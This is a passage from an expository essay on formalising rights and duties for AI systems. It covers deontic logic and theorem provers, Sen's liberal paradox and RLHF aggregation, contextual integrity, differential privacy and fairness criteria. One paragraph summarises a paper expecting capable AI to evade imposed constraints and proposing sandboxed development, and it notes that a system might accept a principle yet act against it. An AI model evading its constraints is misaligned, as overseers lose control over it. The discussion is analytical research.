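2. $O(l \rightarrow \neg e)$ (Retention)
3. $\neg l \rightarrow O\,e$ (Erasure)
4. $\neg l$ (Fact)
5. $O\neg e$ (from 1 and 2, by axiom K)
6. $O\,e$ (from 3 and 4)

Lines 5 and 6 together contradict axiom D. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. When Benzmüller and colleagues gave a version of this example to a theorem prover, it derived an obligation to kill someone called Mary.

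The obvious repair is to write Retention as $l \rightarrow O\neg e$. This removes the contradiction, but the formula is then true of these data simply because $l$ is false. For the same reason, "if the operator processed these data lawfully, it must kill Mary" is also true. A programmer might accept this, since the rule would still govern other data, but logicians usually want each sentence not to follow from the others. Writing Erasure as $O(\neg l \rightarrow e)$ doesn't meet that requirement either, because it follows from Lawfulness.

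A dyadic deontic logic makes the condition part of the operator. $O(e \mid \neg l)$ means that $e$ is obligatory given $\neg l$. Instead of dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, the logic ranks them, and the formula is true if $e$ holds in all the best worlds where $\neg l$ holds. One ranking that works for the example is:

1. The operator processes the data lawfully and keeps them.
2. It processes them unlawfully and erases them.
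3. It processes them unlawfully and keeps them, or processes them lawfully and erases them.

The best world overall is lawful. The operator keeps the data in the best lawful world and erases them in the best unlawful one. So $O(l \mid \top)$, $O(\neg e \mid l)$ and $O(e \mid \neg l)$ are all true, where $\top$ stands for no condition. The Fact only means that the actual world is not the best one. Benzmüller and colleagues used Lennart Åqvist's system E, a dyadic logic. Their software found a model in which all the sentences hold, and a counterexample showing that the duty to kill Mary does not follow from them.

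A drawback of this solution is that the unconditional duty in system E is still to keep the data, $O(\neg e \mid \top)$, because the data are kept in the best world overall. An operator who used software to check whether the data must be erased, without any condition, would get the wrong answer. The software has to include the violation in the condition, so it depends on a person or another program to record the violation.

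Violations also differ from exceptions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses the example of a ban on fences. Dog owners must have a fence, so the ban does not apply to them. Anyone else who puts up a fence breaks the ban and must at least make the fence white. Similarly, a robot that must not record in the bedroom might have to make an exception when the patient falls. If it records without a fall, it violates the rule, and the operator might have to delete the video and tell the patient. A log that marked both cases as "rule applied" would not show that the second was a violation.

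The remedy for a violation may depend on a person's choice. In *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, Dong, van der Torre and Yu consider a tenant who pays the rent late. The lease may automatically give the landlord a claim to a late fee, or it may give the landlord a power to declare a breach, with no fee due until the landlord does so. The landlord and tenant could also agree to move the payment date, leaving no breach to declare. Payment software that charges every late tenant would turn the power into an automatic claim and take away the landlord's chance to be lenient. The paper specifies these options but leaves an exact semantics for later work.

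### Testing logics by machine

No deontic logic is generally accepted, so anyone formalising a law has to choose among several. Benzmüller and colleagues built LogiKEy, a framework for trying them out. It defines each logic inside higher-order logic, which can generalise over properties and functions as well as individuals. Higher-order logic already has strong theorem provers, so users don't have to spend years writing a good one for each new logic.

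In LogiKEy, a deontic formula becomes a function that is true or false at each world. The conditional obligation $O(\psi \mid \varphi)$ becomes

$$\forall w\,\big[\,\big(\varphi(w) \wedge \forall v\,(\varphi(v) \rightarrow w \succeq v)\big) \rightarrow \psi(w)\,\big]$$

where $w \succeq v$ means that world $w$ is at least as good as world $v$. In words, $\psi$ holds at every $\varphi$-world that is at least as good as all the other $\varphi$-worlds. System E takes about 30 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues proved that the translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly if its translation is valid in higher-order logic. A user can then enter some norms and have provers look for consequences while a model finder looks for counterexamples.

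Sometimes the programs find neither. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no method can settle every question in it. The model finder also searches only finite models, and it gave no useful result for one logic of time and agency that requires infinite models.

*Reasoning with Epistemic Rights and Duties* (Lawniczak, Pasetto and colleagues, 2025) used LogiKEy for the first automation of a logic of the right to know. It treats this right as a power, because asking the question creates the duty to answer. In the paper's example, a company uses proprietary software to process a woman's data and improve the placement of advertisements. She has the right to know whether the company processes her data and whether it does so for that purpose, but not whether the software uses a certain mechanism, because that is a trade secret.

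The model contains a set of acceptable states of the woman's knowledge. When she asks a question she is entitled to ask, the program removes every state in which she doesn't know the answer, so the company can comply only by answering. A question about the secret mechanism removes no states. Lawniczak and colleagues checked 24 statements about rights and duties at different points in such a conversation. The provers confirmed 12 and the model finder refuted 12, all as expected. For instance, before she asked anything, the woman already had two rights to know, but the company had no duty to tell her anything.

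The example has only two parties and three facts. It also has no deadlines, though the company's duty means little if it can put off answering forever. Lawniczak and colleagues propose adding time and more parties. A court would probably devote most of its effort to deciding whether trade secrecy covers the mechanism, but the researchers enter that answer by hand.

### Can logic prove that people have rights?

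All these systems take somebody's rights as given. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive rights from the mere fact that a person acts. His argument runs from the agent's own point of view, roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
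5. So I have a claim to them, and others must not interfere.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this claim.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency and held that an agent who denies it contradicts itself.

The argument depends heavily on the step from 4 to 5. A chess player may need her opponent to blunder, but the opponent has no duty to do so. Gewirth can answer that winning at chess is optional, but nobody can pursue any goal without freedom, so an agent cannot consistently accept that others may take it away. An egoist could still resist anyone who interferes with him without believing that they are doing wrong.

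David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised the argument in Isabelle/HOL. According to Benzmüller and colleagues, the provers helped them find and fix some minor issues, and the finished proof shows that the conclusion follows from the stated premises, axioms and definitions. It does not show that those are true. The proof uses axioms about goodness and interference to get from 4 to 5, and the egoist can reject one of them, so both sides can see exactly which line they disagree on.

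The formal conclusion is also weaker than a claim in Hohfeld's sense. The formalisation defines a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with it, but does not specify to whom people owe this obligation. Makinson found the same gap in Kanger's formulas.

In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) want to base the safety of advanced AI on Gewirth's principle. They argue that alignment with human values has no well-defined target because people disagree about morality. They also expect more capable AI systems to be better at evading imposed constraints, whereas a principle that follows from rationality would bind a system more strongly as it became more rational. They propose to develop such systems in a sandbox where a system can only prove theorems, with tasks that progress from understanding formulas to moral reasoning. They say that much of this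 is still a research plan.

The plan has the same weakness as the proof. A system that rejects the axioms behind step 5 has made no logical error, so greater rationality alone would not lead it to accept them. A system might also accept the proof and act against it. Kornai and colleagues discuss this as "Hume's problem", after David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions. They hope to learn by experiment whether deduction should control a system's drives or the drives should control deduction.

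Even a system that always obeyed the principle would need a way to determine what the principle requires. The formalisation does not define "freedom and well-being" or "interferes with"; it only constrains them with a few axioms. For example, if a patient with dementia tries to leave the house at three in the morning and a robot locks the door, the proof does not settle whether the robot violates her freedom or protects her well-being.

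### What to do with a real conflict

The locked door may be a real conflict of duties, unlike the data protection contradiction, which came from the notation. Wright gives a legal example in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*. One law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts by axiom D, even though legislators can easily create one by accident. Removing D is not enough, because $O(p \wedge \neg p)$ still follows from $Op$ and $O\neg p$, and since a contradiction implies everything, every action becomes obligatory.

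Many logicians weaken other rules as well, so that the conflict stays in the system and does no further damage. Wright thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because the driver still doesn't know what to do. His argument comes from Immanuel Kant's philosophy of law, in which people who disagree about their rights are moral equals. None of them may impose a private judgment on the others, so they need a public authority to decide. Kant also wrote that duties cannot conflict. Statutes can, but Wright reads Kant's claim as a demand on the law that officials enforce. Somebody must resolve each conflict and state which rule gives way.

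Wright implements this with answer set programming, in which a program lists every consistent set of conclusions that some rules and facts support. Suppose one rule requires courts to punish killers, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. The program finds three consistent outcomes, in which the court makes an exception to the rule about killers, the rule about minors, or both. Making both exceptions leaves the case undecided, so Wright adds a requirement that there be a ruling, which removes that outcome. A more cautious method would accept only what all the outcomes have in common, which here is just the known fact that a minor has killed someone.

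The program labels each remaining outcome with the exception it needs, and the court's choice then becomes part of the rules. In another of Wright's examples, someone shoots an attacker after trying to retreat. At first, the ban on murder and the permission to use force in self-defence produce two outcomes. Once the programmer writes the long-established exception for self-defence into the ban on murder, the only remaining outcome is that the shooting is permissible.

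This is more transparent than settling a conflict with numerical weights, because anyone can see which rule was overridden. Wright's examples are small, though, and the program has more combinations to search as conflicts increase. Two rules that can each have an exception allow four combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. The method also requires choosing exactly one outcome but gives no basis for the choice. The robot cannot wait for a court at three in the morning, so someone with the authority to decide about the door has to do so beforehand.

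## Can individual rights be reconciled with collective preferences?

In Osman and Sierra's uHelp case, most members ranked security above privacy but still left the identity card number optional. Deciding everything by majority vote doesn't protect such individual choices, since the majority can also vote on matters that concern only one person. Even letting the group's preferences prevail only when everybody agrees can conflict with individual rights.

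The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking social outcomes can meet three conditions at once:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Unanimity*, also called the weak Pareto principle. If everybody prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes, so the rule ranks the pair as that person does.

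An outcome here is a detailed description of a state of society. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, two outcomes differ only in which side one person sleeps on, and that person's preference should decide which outcome ranks higher.

### One book and two readers

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, known as Prude and Lewd. Either nobody reads the book ($n$), Prude reads it ($p$) or Lewd reads it ($l$). Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than leave it to Lewd, so his order is $n$, $p$, $l$. Lewd would enjoy reading it but would enjoy Prude's having to read it even more, so his order is $p$, $l$, $n$. The conditions then require three comparisons:

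- $n$ and $p$ differ only in whether Prude reads. He has the final say, so $n$ ranks above $p$.
- $l$ and $n$ differ only in whether Lewd reads. He has the final say, so $l$ ranks above $n$.
- Both prefer $p$ to $l$, so $p$ ranks above $l$.

Together they form a cycle:

$$p \succ l \succ n \succ p$$

Whichever outcome the rule picks, one of the conditions ranks another outcome above it.

The same thing happens when the two private matters have no outcome in common. Suppose one person has the final say between $a$ and $b$ and ranks the options $d, a, b, c$, while another has the final say between $c$ and $d$ and ranks them $b, c, d, a$. Their rights put $a$ above $b$ and $c$ above $d$. Both prefer $b$ to $c$ and $d$ to $a$, so the collective ranking cycles from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ to $d$ and back to $a$. If both people have the final say over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they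 disagree about it.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two choices in Sen's example are not independent, because at most one person can read the book. Buying a second copy adds an outcome in which both people read it, but the cycle among the other three outcomes remains.

Kenneth Arrow had proved a more famous impossibility theorem in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that he wanted a rule that accepts all preferences, always produces a ranking without cycles, respects unanimity, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and has no dictator whose preferences always prevail. With more than two options, no rule does all of this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) says the usual way out is to let other options affect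 how two options compare. The Borda count does so by giving each option points for its place in each person's ranking. It doesn't avoid Sen's theorem, because Sen's proof never uses the condition that the Borda count drops. In Sen's example, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, $p$ gets 3 points, $n$ gets 2 and $l$ gets 1, so Prude has to read the book.

### Caring about other people's business

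The conflict arises because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, $l$ would suit them both.

Sometimes a designer can safely assume that people have no preferences about what others get or do. If a group is dividing a pie and everybody cares only about their own slice, the rule for combining their preferences doesn't have to handle any other kind. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a liberalism condition and a restricted form of unanimity can hold together. But that condition covers only choices between options that leave everybody else equally well off in their own judgment, and members of a shared platform often mind what others do on it.

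Another possibility is to allow such preferences but give them no weight, which means giving up unanimity. Sen offered his theorem as a criticism of the unanimity condition. Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should be the one to read the book, but Prude wants to protect Lewd from it, while Lewd wants to corrupt Prude. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on social choice calls unanimity spurious when it rests on inconsistent reasons, as when two men both want a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning. A planner has a reason to discount the duellists' agreement because it rests on a mistake, but Prude and Lewd needn't be mistaken about anything, so discounting their agreement requires a moral reason.

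Prude and Lewd may also see the same event differently, and some theorists hoped that allowing for this would soften the conflict. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung showed rights can still clash with unanimity when people describe and understand the options differently.

### Taking rights out of the ranking

Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights limit which outcomes can be ranked and are not part of the ranking itself. On his view, people exercise their rights first, which removes some outcomes, and collective preferences may then rank the rest. Prude removes $p$ by declining to read, and Lewd removes $n$ by picking up the book, which leaves only $l$. Both men prefer $p$ to $l$, so Nozick's reply gives up unanimity as a guide to action. The more rights people have, the less his approach leaves for the group to decide.

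In the same year, Allan Gibbard proposed keeping unanimity and letting some rights lapse. A person's right to have $x$ ranked above $y$ would lapse if insisting on it led, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to something that person likes no better than $y$. Suppose Prude insists on $n$ over $p$. Lewd's right then replaces $n$ with $l$, which Prude likes less than $p$, so Prude's right lapses. Lewd's right to have $l$ above $n$ survives, because unanimity would replace $l$ with $p$, which he likes even better. The final ranking is $p$, $l$, $n$, and Prude reads the book.

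The drawback of Gibbard's rule is that Prude loses his right through a calculation, even if he thinks that nobody should ever have to read such a book. In Hohfeld's terms, the ability to waive a claim is a power, and the rule exercises that power on the holder's behalf. A health app built this way could send a patient's records to a recipient because it predicted that she would give in. The opt-in formula would not allow this, because it requires the patient herself to act.

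Prude could also waive his right himself. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two men agree that Prude alone will read the book. This respects both rights and gives both men an outcome they prefer to $l$, but the agreement is hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, so someone would have to watch him to make sure he reads it.

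The economist Kotaro Suzumura traces a further account of rights back to Nozick's reply. Peter Gärdenfors developed a version in 1981, and Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura another in 1992. They describe rights by a *game form*, which lists the players, the moves open to each, and the outcome of every combination of moves, without mentioning anybody's preferences. With two copies of the book, the game form is:

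| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | Both read | Only Prude reads |
| **Prude does not read** | Only Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Prude has the right to choose the row, and Lewd has the right to choose the column. Neither has a right to a particular outcome or to decide where it falls in the social ranking. If Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read, whatever the other does, only Lewd reads. Both would have preferred that only Prude read, so the game form protects their rights but does not guarantee that their unanimous preferences are respected.

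Game forms fit some ordinary cases better than Sen's condition does. Sen held that people who prefer pink walls to white should be able to have them, even if most of the community prefers white. Suppose Eva wants her wall to match her neighbour Max's, while Max wants the two to differ. Whatever colours the walls are, either Eva or Max would rather change the colour of their own. Giving each the final say over outcomes that differ only in their own wall therefore creates a cycle, even without assuming unanimity. In the game form, each buys paint and uses it, and whoever dislikes the result has still fully exercised their right.

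The account does not explain which moves people should have. A ban on pointing a camera into a neighbour's bedroom removes a move because of what the camera would do to the neighbour. A game form can also record what people lose by making a move, such as the school pickups that uHelp members do not get if they withhold their identity card number, but it cannot determine whether that loss is fair.

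### Feedback from many users

Systems that learn from many people's judgments also aggregate preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model. Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard method ranks responses by their Borda scores if the developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can score each response independently. If Prude and Lewd were the judges and Sen's three outcomes were the responses, the outcome in which Prude reads would score highest.

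The method protects no private choices, and in practice it may not follow even a unanimous preference, because real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank one response below another even when every judge prefers the first, and later work extends this result to richer models.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to RLHF and concludes that a democratic version of the method cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person. He infers that developers should align models with particular groups of users rather than with everyone.

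Mishra's example does not show a conflict. In it, a model can call a political party fascist, deny that it is fascist, or answer that the matter is complicated. From best to worst, one judge ranks these "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that liberal values require ranking "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". The second judge's ranking meets both requirements and respects the judges' only shared preference, "complicated" over "fascist". It is also doubtful that a public statement about a party is anyone's private matter.

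Mishra also concludes that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This does not follow from Sen's theorem, which shows only that every rule fails for some possible set of preferences, not that a given group of users has such preferences. The theorem also concerns a single ranking for everyone, whereas a chatbot can follow each user's wishes in that user's own conversations.

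Mishra's advice that developers publish their voting rule is better supported, because the rule can determine the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which C wins under the Borda count, A under instant runoff, and B under a method called ranked pairs. They propose making the choice of rule explicit. A jury, rather than one person, would rank the responses to a prompt, and a stated rule would combine the rankings before the reward model is trained.

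A better voting rule alone would not protect rights. Conitzer and colleagues discuss *anonymity*, a standard democratic condition that requires the result to stay the same if two voters swap ballots. It conflicts with private rights even without Sen's unanimity condition. Suppose Prude prefers $n$ to $p$, Lewd prefers $p$ to $n$, and the rule follows Prude because the matter is his. If they swap ballots, an anonymous rule still ranks $n$ above $p$, although Prude's ballot now favours $p$. A training process that discards the judges' names therefore cannot give anyone the final say over their own affairs, which requires a record of whose affair each choice is.

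Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several AI systems for groups that disagree. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals could conflict. Parents who choose a strict chatbot for their own children may also object to the one their neighbors choose. Even though each family controls its own chatbot, there may be another outcome that every family prefers, as with the two copies of the book.

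### Ranking only what people agree on

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept that society has no complete ranking of outcomes for an AI system to follow, and propose a partial ranking limited to comparisons on which people generally agree. If people agree that A is better than B and C but disagree about B and C, the system must not choose B or C when A is available, but the ranking does not settle the choice between B and C. Korinek and Balwit regard rights as a common way to express such partial agreement, because rights fix certain entitlements and leave other choices open. People who disagree about outcomes may still agree that each person should be free to choose.

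A partial ranking drops Arrow's requirement of completeness, but it does not avoid Sen's cycle. Prude and Lewd agree on only one comparison, $p$ over $l$. If the ranking also includes the two comparisons that their rights require, the cycle returns, even if other pairs are left unranked. If it includes only the agreed comparison, it rules out $l$, the outcome the two men reach when they choose freely.

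Korinek and Balwit's approach works better if the two men agree that what each person reads is his own business, and put that principle ahead of their wishes about the book. Many people do seem to hold such views, but the approach requires broad agreement. Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement, so a small minority could lose a right that matters mainly to its members.

The theorem means that a specification containing all three of Sen's conditions is inconsistent, so designers should catch it in validation before building the system. For rights such as consent to data sharing, unanimity seems the best condition to give up. The specification can state the rights as limits that no vote or learned score may override, let the group rank the remaining options, and allow a person to waive a right only by a recorded act. Users may then get a result they all like less than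 another, unless they agree on a waiver.

The designer still has to decide which matters are private, and no aggregation rule can settle that. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues for treating alignment as a question of justified governance, partly because majority preferences may conflict with individual liberty even under a workable aggregation rule. In uHelp, for example, a member's identity card number seems private until she offers to collect someone else's child from school.

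## How precisely can privacy and equal treatment be defined?

Whether information is private can depend on the setting, as with the identity card numbers in uHelp. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, around this idea, and researchers have since expressed parts of it in logic. A second exact definition, *differential privacy*, is statistical and addresses almost entirely different questions. Equal treatment also has several exact definitions, but they conflict with one another.

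### Privacy as appropriate flow

Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, starts from social settings such as health care, education and the marketplace, each with its own roles, purposes and norms. A norm about information has five parts: the role of the sender, the role of the recipient, the role of the person the information is about, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information may pass. An interviewer who asks a candidate for bank manager whether she is married breaks a norm, though the same question is fine on a date.

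Confidentiality and consent are transmission principles, and so is the compulsion under which a witness testifies. Control over one's own data, a conception of privacy that the health app's designers could choose, is therefore only one principle among many, and it does not apply everywhere.

The theory can explain objections that a simple division into public and private facts would miss. Drivers on a toll road are in plain view whether they pay with cash or an electronic tag. But a collector who took cash didn't know the drivers' names and soon forgot their cars, while the tag feeds a permanent central record that many other people can consult.

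Contextual integrity can look conservative because it measures new practices against established norms, and Nissenbaum partly accepts this criticism. She treats a broken norm as a warning, then asks whether the change serves the purposes of the setting. For example, secret ballots give voters an equal voice, while members of parliament vote openly because they must answer to the public.

### A medical rule in temporal logic

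*Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, by Barth, Datta and colleagues including Nissenbaum (2006), formalises some aspects of the theory of contextual integrity in temporal logic, whose operators refer to earlier and later moments. In this system, a positive norm allows a transmission *if* some condition holds, and a negative norm allows it *only if* some condition holds.

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, extended this logic to cover the disclosure rules of two American laws. HIPAA governs health records and GLBA governs financial ones. A transmission is lawful if it satisfies at least one positive norm and all the negative ones:

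$$\text{send}(p_1,p_2,m) \rightarrow \Big(\bigvee_i \varphi_i^{+}\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_j \varphi_j^{-}\Big)$$

Here $p_1$ sends message $m$ to $p_2$, each $\varphi_i^{+}$ is a positive norm and each $\varphi_j^{-}$ a negative one.

One positive norm in HIPAA lets a health care provider disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes. If $q$ is the patient and $t$ the type of information, it reads, slightly simplified:

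$$\text{provider}(p_1) \wedge \text{notes}(t) \rightarrow \exists m'\,\big[\text{Once}\;\text{send}(q,p_1,m') \wedge \text{valid}(m')\big]$$

"Once" means "at some earlier time". In words, a provider may disclose the notes only if the patient has sent an authorisation that is valid at the moment of disclosure. A revoked authorisation no longer counts, but revoking it does not make earlier disclosures unlawful.

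Suppose a psychiatrist sends her notes to the patient's family doctor. The purpose is treatment, so the positive norm holds. Without an authorisation, the negative norm fails, and the transmission is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the one for a psychiatrist defending herself in a lawsuit the patient has brought. If she sends a blood test result instead, $\text{notes}(t)$ is false, so the negative norm holds automatically and she needs no authorisation under this rule.

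Other HIPAA rules use the operator "since". For example, a hospital may give out directory information about a patient if it has offered her a chance to object and she has not objected since. The health app's opt-in formula has the same form.

### What the logic leaves to people

A "valid" authorisation must meet a long list of conditions, including that it be in plain language. DeYoung and colleagues leave several of these conditions to an *oracle*, an outside source that supplies the answer. Software also cannot verify that a disclosure is for treatment, since a clerk can pick "treatment" from a menu whatever the true purpose.

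Even so, a computer can do much of the checking. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (2010), by DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, estimates that 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses they formalised, and 12 of the 15 GLBA clauses, need little or no auditing of individual transmissions. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, describes a program for the rest. It marks each condition in a log as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and passes what remains to human auditors. They ran it on simulated logs against the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule. The test shows that the method can handle logs of realistic size, but because the logs were simulated, it doesn't show whether auditors would catch the clerk.

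Early systems could check only simpler norms. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), Barth and colleagues wrote norms in a first-order logic, which can express rules about all senders and patients, but could enforce only norms in propositional logic, which has no quantifiers.

Formalising GLBA also exposed a loophole. A company that receives a customer's data from a bank may pass it on only to recipients the bank could lawfully have sent it to directly. As written, this limit binds only companies that got the data directly from the bank, so the next company to receive it can send it to anyone. DeYoung and colleagues suggest a rule that applies to all data originating at a bank, whoever holds it, and give a formula for the rule.

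These formulas cover the part of the legal right that governs who may disclose what to whom. They omit the duty to keep records secure, which is worded too abstractly in GLBA to formalise, and the rules on how a hospital uses data internally. DeYoung and colleagues also warn that calling a formula a norm doesn't imply that the clause behind it captures an appropriate social norm.

### Whose norms should a language model follow?

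Researchers who test language models for contextual integrity need cases with known correct answers, which they can draw from statutes and court rulings. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes several such tests. GoldCoin generates cases from HIPAA's provisions, and PrivaCI-Bench takes information flows from court decisions and uses the rulings as the correct answers. In another test, ConfAIde, models often revealed information that the context forbade them to share.

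*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that work of this kind takes fixed norms from legal codes, crowdsourcing or the researchers' own judgment, and often reduces the theory to following rules. Laws do not always match the norms people live by. Asking users for their preferences may not help either, since individual preferences can leave out the collective side of privacy.

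Holding the norms fixed can be reasonable. *Position* (2025), which also criticises how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, accepts that norms change constantly and that an analysis uses a snapshot of them. A benchmark built from rulings seems a fair test of whether a model follows those rulings, but it is a much weaker test of whether patients would find the model's disclosures appropriate.

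*Privacy Conductor* proposes taking the decision away from the model. An accountable authority decides in advance which information flows are appropriate and records this in a label, which ordinary software enforces. This avoids relying on models' judgments about such norms, which can change with small variations. But someone still has to foresee the case, and the authority may overlook the paramedic and the unconscious patient, just as whoever wrote the opt-in formula did.

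### Differential privacy

Totals can reveal private information about a person even when nobody discloses a record. If a clinic reports 12 patients with HIV on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, and only one patient joined in between, anyone who knows that she joined can work out her diagnosis.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006 to limit such inferences. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of possible results,

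$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Under $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of a result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection and usually requires more noise.

The simplest example is randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s. Suppose a clinic asks 1,000 patients whether they have ever stopped their medication without telling their doctor. Each patient tosses a coin in private. On heads she tells the truth. On tails she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A patient who has stopped says "yes" with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$, and one who has not says it with probability $\tfrac14$. The likelihood ratio is

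$$\frac{3/4}{1/4} = 3 = e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

Similarly, a patient who has not stopped is three times as likely to answer "no" as one who has. If a patient's doctor thought there was a 10% chance that she had stopped, her "yes" raises it to 25%.

The clinic can still estimate the total. If 400 patients say "yes", about 250 of those answers come from the second coin. The other 150 come from patients who got heads and told the truth. Only half of all patients get heads, so the clinic doubles 150 to get an estimate of 300, with a standard error of about 27.

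Asking the same question repeatedly weakens the protection. If the clinic asks five times and the patients toss fresh coins each time, the ratio can reach $3^5 = 243$. Five "yes" answers would then raise the doctor's estimate from 10% to 96%. This loss of privacy can be calculated exactly, but the calculation does not determine how much loss is acceptable.

Differential privacy covers a narrow part of the legal right to privacy, which is what a result reveals about a person because her data went into it. It doesn't address whether the clinic should have asked for the data, what it may do with the answers, or whether a patient can have hers erased. The definition also permits harmful inferences about groups. If the survey shows that patients under 30 often stop their medication, an insurer could charge all of them more, including those who never took part. Randomly altered answers are also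 sometimes unsuitable because the recipient needs the facts, as a surgeon does with a patient's blood group.

*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) develops a formalism for using the two definitions together. For instance, a contextual norm could let a hospital share individual diagnoses with the treating doctor but publish only statistics, subject to a maximum $\varepsilon$.

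### Definitions of equal treatment

For equal treatment, the pretrial software described earlier is a useful case. Suppose it flags defendants who it predicts will miss their court date. Computer scientists have proposed several criteria for treating two groups of defendants equally:

- *Equal predictive value.* Of the flagged defendants, the same share in each group would actually miss the date. *Calibration* is the version for scores. Among defendants with a score of 30%, about 30% in each group miss the date.
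- *Equal error rates.* Of the defendants who would appear, the software wrongly flags the same share in each group. Of those who would not, it overlooks the same share in each group.
- *Counterfactual fairness.* A defendant's score would have been the same if she had belonged to the other group, with everything that depends on her group changed accordingly.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a causal model. Suppose police patrol one group's neighbourhoods so heavily that the same conduct leads to twice as many arrests. A defendant with four arrests would have had two if she had belonged to the other group, so a score that counts arrests is unfair to her by this definition. Someone who believes that arrests reflect only conduct would build a different model and approve the same score. No one can tell from arrest records alone which model is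 right.

### Why they conflict

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B would miss their court date. In both groups, 60% of the software's flags are correct (its precision), and it flags 60% of those who would miss the date (its recall).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss the date | 500 | 200 |
| Would appear | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
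| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A defendant who would have appeared in court is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B, although precision and recall are the same for both groups.

Alexandra Chouldechova derived the general relation. With base rate $p$, precision $PPV$ and recall $TPR$, the false positive rate is

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot TPR$$

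If precision and recall are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. A calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups among defendants who would appear in court and also among those who would not, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. This conflict arises in almost any real data, whereas the one in Sen's theorem arises only for some combinations of preferences.

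A court could instead require equal error rates. If recall stays at 60% and the false positive rate must be 10% in both groups, the software can wrongly flag only 50 people in group A. Precision in group A then rises to 86% but stays at 60% in group B, so flagged defendants in group B can object that a flag is much weaker evidence against them than against those in group A.

Both complaints are reasonable, and which matters more depends on what the court does with a flag. Wrong flags do little harm if the court only texts people a reminder of their court date. If the court detains people who are flagged, it is hard to justify wrongly flagging 40% of the people in group A who would have appeared.

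The court may also be able to change the base rates, which the theorems take as given, though measuring the software's accuracy alone would not show how. If many defendants in group A miss their court dates because they have no transport or childcare, providing these might bring the 500 down to 200, and the conflict would disappear.

### What European courts compare

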